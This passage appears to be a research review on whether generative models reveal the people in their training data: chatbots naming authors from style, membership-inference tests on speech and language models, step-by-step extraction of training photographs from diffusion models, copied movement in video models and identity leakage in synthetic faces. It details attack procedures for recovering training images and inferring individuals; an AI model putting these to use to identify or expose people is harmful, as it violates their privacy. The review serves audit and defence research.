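*Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) keeps the subject even narrower. It analyses reports on American law from the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers. The reports share an audience and format. The analysis maps them by features such as sentence structure and scores how well they form groups, from −1 (badly mixed) to 1 (cleanly separated). Grouping by author scores 0.41 and grouping by topic −0.31. Analysts do specialise, though, and the paper doesn't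 present individual style as the only possible explanation.

A change of subject can reverse a stylistic difference between two writers. Wang describes a study by Mikros and Argiri of Greek newspaper articles by two journalists who both wrote about politics and culture. The journalist who wrote longer sentences on one subject wrote shorter sentences on the other. The frequency of grammatical words also varied with the subject. A recogniser that learned these habits from the political articles could therefore confuse the two journalists in their culture articles.

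### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that style can identify a writer independently of subject matter. Grammatical words alone can distinguish novelists, and legal analysts' writing clusters by author even when they write for the same readers in the same format. Rewriting the private reviews with instructions to keep every point removed more than 60% of correct answers. The topic of the reviewed paper identified the reviewer only 2% of the time, so the reviewers' own contribution must have identified them. Claude also named Patrick Stevens from two paragraphs about jiu-jitsu, a subject on which he had published almost nothing. If so, changing the subject gives a well-known writer little protection.

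The other reading is that style mostly adds to topical clues. Opus named a co-author for 18 papers from the title and abstract alone, against 26 with the full text, and rewriting barely affected the results for stories and papers. Lermen and colleagues identified people by facts and tastes after discarding most of their prose. In the news experiments, style helped only slightly, and only after a search by subject had produced a short list. Barkhordar and Thapa found that what looked like recognition of style mostly came from length and documentation. On this reading, a model first narrows the candidates by what the text says, and phrasing at most decides among the few who remain. A well-known writer who strays from their usual subjects would then be fairly safe from identification.

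There is strong evidence that programs trained on long samples from a modest number of people pick up a signal independent of subject matter. When a chatbot names someone from a single text, the evidence fits the second reading at least as well. None of the controlled tests has given such a model new prose by many familiar writers who were all saying the same thing. Stevens's case comes closest, but it involves one person and the result was unstable.

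### An experiment that would decide

A small experiment controlled for subject matter more than 20 years ago. Van Halteren's *Cross-genre and -topic authorship recognition on Dutch human and LLM-generated essays* describes a collection of texts by eight students, who each wrote nine texts on set subjects, including smoking, football and Little Red Riding Hood. Because everyone wrote on every subject, subject alone couldn't identify anyone. In *New machine learning methods demonstrate the existence of a human stylome*, Van Halteren, Baayen and colleagues (2005) report that they could tell the students apart with very high probability, using about ten times as many features as earlier researchers had assumed were needed. But features that separate eight people may not separate 8,000, and a language model could not have named these students from memory.

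A version for current models would need several hundred people with a lot of public writing, and a similar number with little. Each would write two unsigned pieces of about 1,000 words, one on their usual subject and one on an assigned subject that none of them had written about. For the assigned piece, everyone would use the same facts and make the same points in the same order. Researchers would then ask a model to name the author of each piece, without giving it web search or a list of candidates.

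Suppose the model names half of the well-known writers from the pieces on their usual subjects. If style is an independent signal, the model should still name a large share of them from the assigned pieces. If style mostly adds to topical clues, the model's accuracy should fall close to zero. The researchers should then repeat the test with a list of all the participants. Picking one person out of 500 takes only about nine bits of information, so style might be enough to pick the writer from a list even if it isn't enough to name them without one.

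The researchers could also have one participant write up another's outline and see whose name the model gives. As in any naming test, they would need to count the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Researchers already routinely train recognisers by comparing people who write on the same subject. Wegmann and colleagues, for example, train theirs to tell apart authors who write about roughly the same thing.

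People may write more stiffly about an assigned subject, and a columnist might drop the jokes that make the column recognisable. If the model failed to identify the writers, the researchers would need to use a recogniser trained on each person's public writing to check that the assigned pieces still contained that person's style.

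## Testing whether speech models remember the voices they were trained on

Identity is easier to separate from content in speech than in writing, because researchers can give people a script. The words then give no clue to who is speaking. If a speech model imitates some readers better because it trained on them, it must have stored something about how they sound. Cai and colleagues ran this kind of test on three text-to-speech models, and their results are the clearest evidence so far that a generative model can store a person's identity apart from content.

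### How a model uses a reference recording

Older text-to-speech systems could speak only in a fixed set of voices. Modern ones can speak in the voice of any reference recording. During training, the model receives the transcript of a recording and a piece of the same recording, and has to reproduce the speech. It learns to take the words from the transcript and the voice from the piece. After training on enough different speakers, it can do the same for someone new.

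*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that receives the reference recording in two forms. A compressed version of the recording goes before the audio the model will generate, and a speaker embedding influences every part of the new audio.

Cai and colleagues tested three models that generate speech in different ways. XTTS-v2 generates it token by token. F5-TTS turns noise into a whole stretch of speech, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. CosyVoice2 combines the two methods. Its language model produces a sequence of sound tokens, and its acoustic decoder turns them into detailed sound.

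### Two questions about membership

To separate memory from cloning, Cai and colleagues gave a model reference recordings of people in its fine-tuning data and people outside it, then compared how closely it imitated each group.

The researchers used two collections of scripted speech. VCTK contains about 44 hours from 110 English speakers with various accents, who each read around 400 sentences. The British Dialect dataset contains 31 hours from 120 speakers of six regional varieties. The researchers took 100 people from each collection and reserved 50 for developing the test. They fine-tuned each model on recordings of some of the other 50 and used the rest of that group as outsiders. The fine-tuning sets contained 5,000 recordings from VCTK and 3,000 from the British collection.

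A speaker-level test checks whether any of a person's speech was in the fine-tuning data. The tester gives the model three recordings of the person, one at a time, and asks it to speak the same words. The tester then joins the real recordings together, does the same with the generated ones, and computes a speaker embedding for each joined recording, as in speaker verification. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is above a threshold, the tester concludes that the person's speech was in the data.

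The record-level question is whether one particular recording was in the training data. Speaker embeddings are poorly suited to this because they are meant to be the same for everything a person says, so they discard the pauses and changes of pitch that distinguish one recording from another. Cai and colleagues instead used WavLM, a network that represents speech moment by moment. They compared the real and generated speech at each of its 24 layers, which capture different kinds of detail.

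The real recording and the imitation rarely have the same timing. A vowel might last a fifth of a second in the first and a quarter of a second in the second, so software first has to match up the corresponding moments. Without this matching, the test did little better than guessing. A small neural network then turns the sequence of similarities into one score.

Using the wrong kind of embedding made both tests worse. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, speaker embeddings gave an AUC of 0.98 on the speaker-level test but 0.81 on the record-level test, where WavLM gave 0.90. Two standard summaries of the sound spectrum gave 0.60 and 0.63 on the speaker-level test.

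The record-level test is also harder to run, because the tester must know which public model the product was built from and fine-tune a copy of it to train the scoring network. The speaker-level test requires only recordings and access to the product, so a voice actor could arrange one without the company's help.

### How much the models gave away

All three models leaked information about both questions. The speaker-level AUC was above 0.80 in every test and close to 1.0 for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on the British recordings. XTTS-v2 leaked least, with AUCs of 0.84 on VCTK and 0.95 on the British recordings. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning XTTS-v2 doesn't directly change the component that produces the final sound. The record-level AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

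On average, imitations were only slightly better when the speaker was in the training data. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, the average similarity between real and generated voices was about 0.04 higher for these speakers, on a scale that goes up to 1. Most of the likeness therefore came from the reference recording, and the test could detect the small improvement from memory because it was consistent.

A positive result is stronger evidence that a speaker was in the training data than that a particular recording was. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders, the test on CosyVoice2 caught 85% of the speakers in the fine-tuning data but only 28% of the recordings. Even for speakers, a positive result is weaker evidence when few of the people tested were in the data. If 1,000 voice actors ran the test and a company had trained on ten of them, the test would on average flag between eight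 and nine of the ten, along with about ten of the other 990. A flagged actor would therefore have slightly less than an even chance of having been in the data.

The speaker-level AUC rose from about 0.87 with one recording of a person to nearly 1.0 with seven to nine. It would be easy to find that many recordings of a public figure.

#### Memory of a voice and memory of a recording

Some of the most informative results come from changing one part of the experiment at a time. The table gives the AUC for CosyVoice2 on VCTK.

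| Condition | Speaker-level | Record-level |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Half of the main words in the text replaced with similar-sounding ones | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Only the acoustic decoder fine-tuned | near 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Only the language model fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning stopped early | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Clearly audible noise added to the reference | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Only the first fifth of the reference supplied | 0.70 | 0.66 |

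Fine-tuning only the acoustic decoder barely weakened the speaker-level test but greatly weakened the record-level test. Fine-tuning only the language model did the reverse. The model therefore seems to store a person's general sound mostly in the acoustic decoder, and the rhythm and pitch of particular recordings mostly in the language model. Speaker identity was also detectable early in training, with a speaker-level AUC of 0.79 after 2,500 steps, a twentieth of the usual number.

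These results help with a weakness in the speaker-level test, which may have partly detected recordings used in training. Cai and colleagues picked the test recordings of fine-tuned speakers with a different random seed from the training recordings, which doesn't prevent overlap. If they divided each group of 50 speakers evenly, about half of the available VCTK recordings and four-fifths of the British ones went into fine-tuning, so many of the test recordings may have been training recordings too. But the test worked almost as well when they changed the words or left the language model alone, although both changes weakened the memory of particular recordings, so most of the signal probably came from the voice itself.

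The record-level test, conversely, could have succeeded partly by recognising speakers, because some of its outside recordings came from people who were not in the fine-tuning data. The researchers repeated the test with outside recordings only from speakers the model had trained on. It still did clearly better than chance, and about as well as before at strict thresholds, so speaker recognition could not fully explain its success.

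#### The most exposed recordings and speakers

Recordings with little silence were much easier to detect. The record-level AUC was 0.94 for recordings that were less than 20% silence and 0.75 for those that were more than 60% silence. Long recordings were easier to detect than short ones (0.92 for those over five seconds, 0.86 for those under two). Recordings with many consonants per syllable or a lot of high-pitched sound, such as the hiss of an "s", were also easier to detect.

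Some of these differences may come from the test rather than the model's memory, since a recording with more speech gives the test more to compare. Differences linked to high-pitched sound are more likely to reflect memory. Speech models have trouble reproducing high-pitched sound, so a close match is more likely to depend on the model having trained on that recording.

At the speaker level, men were slightly easier to detect than women, and speakers in the British collection were easier to detect than those in VCTK. Cai and colleagues suggest that strong regional accents leave clearer traces. If so, some of what the models stored was speaking habit rather than the shape of a speaker's throat and mouth. But the two collections also differ in size and possibly in how much the test recordings overlapped with the training data, so accent may not explain the difference. The main results can't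 separate habit from timbre because the speaker embedding combines them.

### An earlier test on recognition systems

An older experiment, *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023), used test recordings that did not overlap with the training recordings. It tested systems that recognise speakers rather than imitate them. The researchers expected such a system to cluster a person's embeddings more tightly, and separate them further from strangers' embeddings, if it had trained on that person. They summarised these two properties in 103 numbers, which a small neural network trained on a stand-in system used to predict whether the person was in the training data.

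Chen and colleagues trained five kinds of system on each of three collections. They held back about half of each training speaker's recordings so that they could test the systems only on recordings the systems had not trained on. The AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.99 on the two English collections and from 0.70 to 0.88 on the Chinese collection, KeSpeech. The Chinese systems had trained on about 16 recordings per person, compared with about 95 in the larger English collection, and the researchers think people with fewer recordings left weaker traces.

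The systems that leaked most were usually those that had adapted most closely to their training speakers. The table shows this for LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, using equal error rates in per cent.

| System | Error on training speakers | Error on new speakers | AUC of the membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-GE2E | 0.31 | 8.08 | 0.99 |
| Res-AP | 0.15 | 6.84 | 0.99 |
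| VGG-GE2E | 0.24 | 5.66 | 0.97 |
| Raw-AAM | 0.20 | 2.56 | 0.86 |
| TDNN-CE | 0.36 | 2.39 | 0.90 |

The pattern, which was weaker on the other two collections, suggests that recognisers that make few errors on new speakers would leak less information. But even the two systems that generalised best here leaked a good deal about voices in recordings they had never processed.

### The same question about writers

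Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, studied the speaker-level question for text. Their tester has a few samples of someone's writing and wants to know whether a developer fine-tuned a language model on anything by that person. For each sample, the tester divides the fine-tuned model's probability by the original model's. The person's score is the average logarithm of these ratios. If one email is eight times as probable after fine-tuning and another is twice as probable, the base-2 logarithms are 3 and 1, and the score is 2. Without the division, a bland email could score high even if the model had never been fine-tuned on that person's writing, because any model can predict it easily.

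The researchers fine-tuned small models on three collections and tested them on held-back texts. The AUC was 0.88 for 136 email senders at the energy company Enron, 0.66 for 2,839 news websites, which stood in for people, and 0.56 for 5,194 Reddit users. During fine-tuning, the models kept getting better at predicting new texts by the people in the data and worse at predicting texts by everyone else, so they were adapting to the people as well as to the particular texts.

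Kandpal and colleagues explain the differences between the collections with an upper limit on a person's expected score. If the models fit their data perfectly, that score is at most the person's share of the fine-tuning data multiplied by a measure of how much their writing differs from everyone else's. The average Enron sender's share was about 38 times the average Reddit user's, and emails contain distinctive names and signatures.

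The Enron result is weaker evidence about style than the speech results, because a signature is content. Habitual phrases do make detection easier, though. When the researchers inserted the same five-token phrase into every article from a website, the AUC for the news collection rose from 0.63 to 0.69. Repeated articles also contributed to the original news result, whose AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when the researchers removed the duplicates.

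Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a language model's training data contained information about a person, without needing any of that person's writing. They give the model a few clues about the person, question it with techniques borrowed from police interviewing, and decide from how similar its answers are. The AUC was as high as 0.97. This method detects learned facts about a person rather than their style, so it could work for someone who has never published anything but whom others have written about. It could also miss a person whom Kandpal and colleagues' test detects, if the model had learned the person's phrasing but no facts about them.

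### From fine-tuning to pre-training

Cai and colleagues' results apply to models fine-tuned on a few thousand recordings by a few dozen people, not to models pre-trained on much larger collections. If they divided the speakers evenly, each person in the VCTK data supplied about 4% of the recordings. One speaker's share of a pre-training collection is usually tiny, which by Kandpal and colleagues' reasoning should leave a weaker trace. In line with this, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that a common type of audio generator memorises more as its training set gets smaller.

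Tests on text have also worked worse after pre-training. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that tests for single texts did no better than guessing on pretrained language models, and that earlier successes often came from flaws in the experiments. Pooling many texts from one source worked much better, which suggests that testing for a person would work better than testing for a single record. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which matches training texts with comparable outside texts, found that curated mathematics was much easier to detect than any other type of data.

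There are still reasons to expect models to remember some voices from pre-training. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey, describes work by Tseng and colleagues, who could tell with high accuracy whether a given speaker was in the pre-training data of networks that learn to represent speech rather than generate it. Claude Fable 5.2 can name who wrote thousands of texts without help, which also suggests that pre-training can store the identity of people who appear often enough. A radio presenter with thousands of hours of broadcasts online may be the spoken equivalent of a heavily published writer, but these speech experiments don't test anyone like that.

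Cai and colleagues' speaker-level tests are also limited by the number of speakers. With an even split, each test compared about 25 people from the fine-tuning data with about 25 outsiders. One per cent of 25 people is less than one person, so the reported false-alarm rates must come from repeated samples of the same few voices. They can't show how often the test would confuse someone with a similar-sounding stranger in a group of thousands.

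### A voice without a reference recording

All of Cai and colleagues' tests require the tester to supply a recording of the voice. A successful test shows that the model was trained on that person's speech, but not that someone without a recording could extract the voice from the model. No study appears to have recovered a particular training speaker's voice from a speech model's weights alone.

The closest result comes from music. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave ACE-Step 1.5, a model that turns lyrics into songs, the words of 2,000 songs by 100 popular artists. They gave it no recordings or descriptions of the music, and disguised any artist's name that appeared in that artist's own lyrics. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the artist from the numbers inside the part of the model that processes lyrics. It was right 34% of the time, compared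 with 8.5% for a classifier that used word counts and 1% for random guessing.

The generated music contained some information about the artist's identity. A classifier that analysed only the generated audio identified the right artist 11% of the time, compared with 45% for the artists' real recordings. Genre explains only part of the classifier's accuracy, because it still did better than chance among artists of the same genre.

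However, this isn't good evidence that the model reproduced anyone's voice. When the model also wrote its own description of the song before generating it, its songs sounded more like the originals in melody and structure, but often had a different vocal timbre or a singer of a different gender. The audio classifier may also have relied on the sung words, or on the model's tendency to set similar lyrics to similar music. Because the developers haven't documented the training data, Vohra and colleagues couldn't compare artists who were in it with similar artists who weren't.

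*VoiceDesigner* (Hai, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a voice from a written description, such as a speaker's age and manner, with no reference recording. Some of its voices will resemble real people by chance. Lee and colleagues suspect that a speech model can hold information about a voice even when developers leave that speaker out of its training data, because it has learned so much about how voices vary. To test whether a model remembers its training speakers, researchers would therefore need to generate many voices from descriptions and check whether they resemble those speakers more often than they resemble comparable people outside the training data.

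## Extraction attacks and leakage audits on image and video models

Researchers have been recovering training photographs from image models since 2023, many of them showing recognisable people, whereas nobody appears to have recovered a training speaker's voice from a speech model's weights alone. It is harder to tell whether an image or video model can reproduce someone's appearance or way of moving in a scene that was not in its training data, and few researchers have tested this for movement.

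### Recovering training photographs

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, attacked Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 160 million captioned pictures. Such a model normally draws a different picture each time it receives the same caption, because it starts from different random noise. If many of the pictures come out nearly identical, the model is probably reproducing one from memory. The attack had four steps:

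1. Find the pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training data, and take the captions of the top 350,000.
2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total.
3. Flag a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures are all nearly identical to one another.
4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training data.

The researchers compared pictures by the root mean square difference between their pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For step 3, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the largest difference between matching tiles, because pictures with plain grey backgrounds otherwise scored as similar.

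The attack recovered 94 training images to within a distance of 0.15, or 109 including near-copies that the researchers recognised by eye. The larger count is about one image for every 3,200 captions. In 58% of the recovered images, the main subject was a recognisable person. For example, given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the model reproduced a portrait of her from its training data at a distance of 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

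Most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. This overstates the role of duplication, since that search covered only duplicated images. The researchers also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the training data and recovered none. They recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried, and 3 of the 500 most unusual, from Google's Imagen, a larger model that had trained for longer on fewer pictures. Those three unusual images each appeared only once in the training data, so having only one photograph online doesn't guarantee that it can't be extracted.

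Removing duplicate training images reduces copying but does not eliminate it. The researchers trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and recovered 1,280 of them from about a million generated images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and retrained, they recovered 986. They expect deduplication to help more with larger collections, where copying depended more strongly on duplication.

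The CIFAR-10 experiment also showed that a small distance between pictures doesn't prove copying. Nearly all of the generated images within 0.05 of a training picture were plain blue skies or green landscapes. The researchers therefore checked whether the nearest training picture was unusually close compared with the 50 nearest. A generated sky 0.06 from one photograph is not a copy if many other sky photographs are about as close, but a generated car 0.07 from its nearest training picture probably is one if nearly every other picture is more than 0.2 away.

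#### Later attacks

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, matched the earlier attack with several orders of magnitude less computation. He also found copies that reproduce most of a training picture but change part of it. Newer systems still produced such copies, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered images from Stable Diffusion without any captions or access to the training data. They partly covered a picture with noise, let the model remove it, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. The picture changed until it settled into one that the model kept restoring, and many of these stable pictures were memorised training images. Two showed furnished rooms that online shops use to advertise artworks,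 with a different artwork pasted onto the same wall each time. Software that compares whole pictures can treat such advertisements as different, which may be why some copies survive deduplication.

Sharma and Martiniani also describe earlier findings by Somepalli and colleagues that captions affect copying about as much as duplication does, and that models trained without captions copy much less. This puts people whose photographs are captioned with their names at greater risk, because a user can use the name to call up the picture.

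People can also fine-tune an image model on a small set of pictures and publish the model. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a way to recover the pictures from such models when their weights are public. As with writers and speakers, people who make up a large share of the data should be more exposed.

#### A new picture of a real person

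All of these attacks look for near-copies of specific training images. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable one, but the nearest training image was more than 0.3 away. They didn't count this as memorisation, although they acknowledged that new pictures of real people can also harm privacy. The model had clearly learned what Obama looks like, so counting copied images can't show how many people a model can depict.

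### Copied frames and copied movement

A generated video can copy a training clip's appearance, its movement, or both. An early definition by Rahman, Perera and Patel counted a video as memorised only if every frame matched a training clip in both appearance and movement, so a video of a new character performing a copied movement would not count. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, measured memorisation of appearance and movement separately.

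For content, they converted each frame into an embedding designed for detecting copies. They compared every generated frame with every frame of the training clip and kept the highest cosine similarity. A score above 0.4 counted as copying, so one copied frame was enough to count the whole video as a copy.

For movement, they used optical flow, which represents the change from one frame to the next as a small arrow at each pixel. The arrow shows which way, and how far, whatever was at that pixel has moved. The arrows don't record colour or appearance, so a person and a robot making the same gesture in the same part of the frame have similar arrows. The score works as follows:

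1. Compute the arrows between each frame and the next, for both the generated video and the training clip.
2. At each pixel, take the cosine similarity of the two videos' arrows, which is −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. Average this over all the pixels.
4. Average the result over three successive steps. Do this for every three-step stretch of one video against every such stretch of the other, and keep the highest value.

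Suppose a frame has only two pixels. In the training clip, their arrows are (3, 4) and (2, 0), where the first number is movement to the right and the second is movement downwards. In the generated video, they are (6, 8) and (0, 5). The first pixel's arrows point the same way, so their similarity is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1. The second pixel's arrows are at right angles, so they score 0. The average for this step is 0.5. If the next two steps score 0.8 and 0.9, the average for the three-step stretch is about 0.73. Chen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as copied movement.

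#### The filter for camera movement

When a camera turns left, everything in the picture shifts right, and all the arrows point the same way. Any two clips with the same camera movement will therefore score close to 1, whatever they show. To exclude such cases, the researchers sorted the arrows by direction and computed the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of arrows pointing in each direction. The entropy is 0 if every arrow points the same way and 3 bits if the arrows are spread evenly over eight directions. The filter ignores movement with an entropy below a threshold, as well as frames in which almost nothing moves.

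The filter raised the score's AUC from 0.758 to 0.974, measured against people's judgements of whether generated videos had copied a training clip. Much of what the unfiltered score picked up was ordinary camera work.

#### How often the models copied

Chen and colleagues then tried to make several public models copy clips from WebVid-10M, a collection of about ten million captioned videos. They prompted the models with the captions of 500 of its most duplicated clips. They also tested RaMViD, which takes no prompts and was trained on UCF-101, a much smaller collection of human action videos. The table gives the percentage of generated videos they counted as copies.

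| Model | Copied content | Copied movement |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0 | 33.1 |
| LaVie | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8 | 19.3 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9 | 22.7 |
| RaMViD | 45.0 | 23.8 |

The two VideoCrafter models copied movement five or six times as often as content. A developer who checked only for copied frames would have missed most of the copying.

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to trigger copying. Some of the matches may also be coincidental. Flags wave in similar ways, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often the generated videos would match comparable clips from outside the training data. Their human judges could see that two movements were alike, but not whether the model had memorized one of them.

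The researchers also found a way to detect copying while the model is still generating a video. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it. If the prompt makes an unusually large difference to how successive frames change, the model is probably reproducing a memorised movement. This signal had an AUC of 0.81 after the first step and 0.93 when averaged over all 50, so a service could stop the video and ask for a different prompt.

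#### Testing whether a clip was in the training data

*VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a tester who has a clip can find out if a video generator was trained on it. Another AI model describes the clip in words, and the tester gives this description to the generator several times. The tester then measures how closely the generated frames match the clip's most distinctive frames, and how little the scene changes from one generation to the next, since a model's output should vary less when it has memorized the clip.

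With no other information, the test had an AUC of 0.97 on InstructVideo, 0.83 on AnimateDiff and 0.78 on Mira. However, the clips from outside the training data came from a different collection and may have looked different for that reason alone. To measure this, the researchers trained a classifier on the original clips without using the video generators. Its AUC was 0.75 for InstructVideo, 0.68 for AnimateDiff and 0.82 for Mira. Memorization must therefore account for much of the result on the first two models, but the Mira result could come mostly from differences between the collections. Even when the test could learn from labelled examples, as the classifier did, its AUC on Mira was only 0.87.

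Movement was a weak clue on AnimateDiff, where a signal based on optical flow had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for scene stability. The optical-flow signal measured how consistent the movement was across generations, not how closely it matched the clip. Wang and colleagues think that video models learn the general pattern of a movement and vary the details. If so, the exact copying that Chen and colleagues found may be largely confined to clips that appear many times in the training data.

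### One clip's movement and a person's way of moving

A model can copy the movement in one clip without learning how the person moves. For example, a model trained on a clip of a woman crossing a street might repeat her movement with a different character. Someone who knows the clip might recognise it, but the model may not have learned how she climbs stairs. Another model, trained on hundreds of clips of her, might give her walk to a stranger in a new scene without matching any single clip. Cai and colleagues drew the same distinction for speech when they tested separately for memory of a recording and memory of a voice.

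The optical-flow score can detect only the first kind of copying. It compares the same positions in the two frames, so one walk filmed from the front and from the side would score low. If the same person walks left in one clip and right in the other, most of the arrows reverse and the score could be negative. The score also ignores the length of the arrows. Two walkers who swing their arms at the same moments, one by 30 degrees and the other by 16, would have arrows pointing in much the same directions, even though the size of the swing distinguishes them.

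Chen and colleagues cite research on gait as a reason to worry about copied movement. But the examples they show are a rotating pattern, a plane flying over a road sign and a waving flag. They didn't test whether any generated person walks like someone in the training data.

A proper test would compare people who appear in many training clips with similar people who appear in none. Researchers would generate videos of each person walking, reduce the videos to skeletons to remove faces and clothes, and run a gait recogniser trained on other recordings. If the model has memorised how its training subjects walk, the recogniser should match their generated walks to their real ones more often than it does for people who weren't in the training clips.

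It is hard to tell a video model whom to show, because captions seldom name the people who walk through a video. Many video generators can start from a still picture, which would help. A photograph shows someone's build and posture but very little of how they move, so if the generated movement matched the real person's more closely for people in the training data than for others, the extra likeness would have to come from the weights.

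No study appears to have tested whether a video or motion generator reproduces the gait of someone in its training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) comes close by using gait recognisers to test a motion generator. But that generator is designed to re-encode a recording to make it reveal less about the person recorded. The test therefore concerns the person in the input, not anyone in the training data.

*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) traces a generated movement back to the training clips that influenced it most, by measuring how much each clip improves the model's ability to produce that movement. This might help auditors detect when a model leaks someone's personal style. If the clips behind a supposedly generic walk nearly all showed the same person, this would be good evidence that the model had copied that person's gait.

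### Training identities in synthetic faces

Researchers have studied faces much more than movement. Faces raise the same problem as style, since a generator can show a real person in a picture that doesn't match any photograph it trained on.

In *This Face Does Not Exist ... But It Might Be Yours!*, Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2020) used five face-matching programs to look for the identities of training subjects in faces generated by StyleGAN2, which produces realistic portraits of people who supposedly don't exist. Some of the programs detected a leak and others didn't.

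*This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) describes a generator trained on many photographs of each person. Some of the faces it generated clearly showed a training subject in different poses. An attacker can detect this by training a face classifier on photographs of people who may have been in the training data and checking whether the generated faces cluster around some of them. The attacker doesn't need the photographs the generator trained on, which makes this the visual counterpart of the speaker-level test.

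In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) examined six collections of artificial faces that other researchers had made to replace photographs of real people in training face recognition systems. They compared every artificial face with every photograph in the generator's training data and inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each collection. All six collections contained faces that several observers agreed were training subjects. Some of the artificial pictures were slightly altered copies of training photographs, while others showed the same person with a different pose and lighting. One collection, DCFace, leaked training subjects even though its makers had removed faces that were too similar to the training photographs.

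The researchers also found that almost every artificial face had at least one training photograph that a face recogniser would accept as the same person, even when set to confuse strangers only once in 10,000 comparisons. They warned against relying on this result. Some of the most similar pairs showed young children, whom both people and software find hard to tell apart. Others contained no face at all, and some didn't look like the same person to a human observer.

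### How much resemblance to expect by chance

The size of the training collection may explain most of those matches. Several of the generators were trained on CASIA-WebFace, which contains about 494,000 photographs. If a recogniser wrongly matches strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, a new face will match about 49 of those photographs by chance. With 70,000 photographs, the expected number is seven, and the chance of no match is about one in a thousand if the comparisons are independent, so almost every face would have a match even if the generator had memorised nobody.

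Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, confirmed this by comparing nine synthetic face collections with real photographs, including some that the generators had never used. At a threshold that wrongly matches strangers once in 1,000 comparisons, practically every artificial face in all nine collections matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real photographs, although five of the collections were made without it. The researchers call this "phantom leakage". Some celebrities may appear in more than one collection, which could explain a few of the matches, but real people in CASIA-WebFace also had lookalikes above the threshold among the other people in the dataset.

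The result also depended heavily on which face-recognition program was used. One matched 0.3% of the faces in HyperFace, a synthetic collection, to photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, while another matched 97.4%.

#### A score that allows for lookalikes

Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose Scaled Overlap, a score for how closely artificial faces resemble real people. They match each real face with the most similar face of anyone else in the collection, and each artificial face with the most similar real one. The score is 100 times the AUC for telling artificial faces from real ones by how close their matches are. A score of 50 means artificial faces are no closer to real people than real strangers are to one another, and a higher score means they are closer.

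The researchers averaged the similarities from five recognisers to limit the effect of any one program's errors. They scored individual images, and also whole identities using the average embedding of each person's pictures. The table lists the five highest identity scores from 36 comparisons.

| Synthetic collection | Real photographs | Used to make the collection? | Identity score | Image score |
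|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 93.3 | 53.7 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 47.6 | 26.8 |
| DCFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 45.3 | 27.5 |

Only three comparisons scored above 50, and all three involved photographs used to make the synthetic collection. The score therefore avoided the older method's false alarms.

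SFace2's individual pictures were less like real photographs than photographs of different real people were like one another. Yet the average of its pictures of one invented person was often unusually close to a real person. A search for copied pictures would have missed this resemblance. CemiFace's image score was above 50 only because five of the 55 pictures of each identity were copies of real photographs. Without them, the image score fell to 49 but the identity score stayed at 89.

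CemiFace also shows that a leak doesn't have to come from the photographs a generator trained on. Its generator trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the identity score for that dataset was only 44.4. The high score was for WebFace4M, which had shaped the identities that the generator received as input, much as a voice-cloning model receives a recording.

A collection that scores below 50 can still contain copies of real photographs. Suppose a collection of 500,000 pictures scores 15, and someone replaces 1% of them with exact copies of real photographs, which score 100. The new score is 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 100, or about 16, even though the collection now contains 5,000 copies. The score measures how common leakage is, so someone still has to look at the closest pairs to find the people affected.

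#### Why claims about style need the same comparison

A claim that a model has reproduced someone's style needs the same kind of baseline, because people's habits overlap too. If a video model trained on thousands of people, even a walk it invented would resemble some of theirs by chance. The researcher has to show that generated walks are closer to those of the training subjects than to those of similar people the model never trained on.

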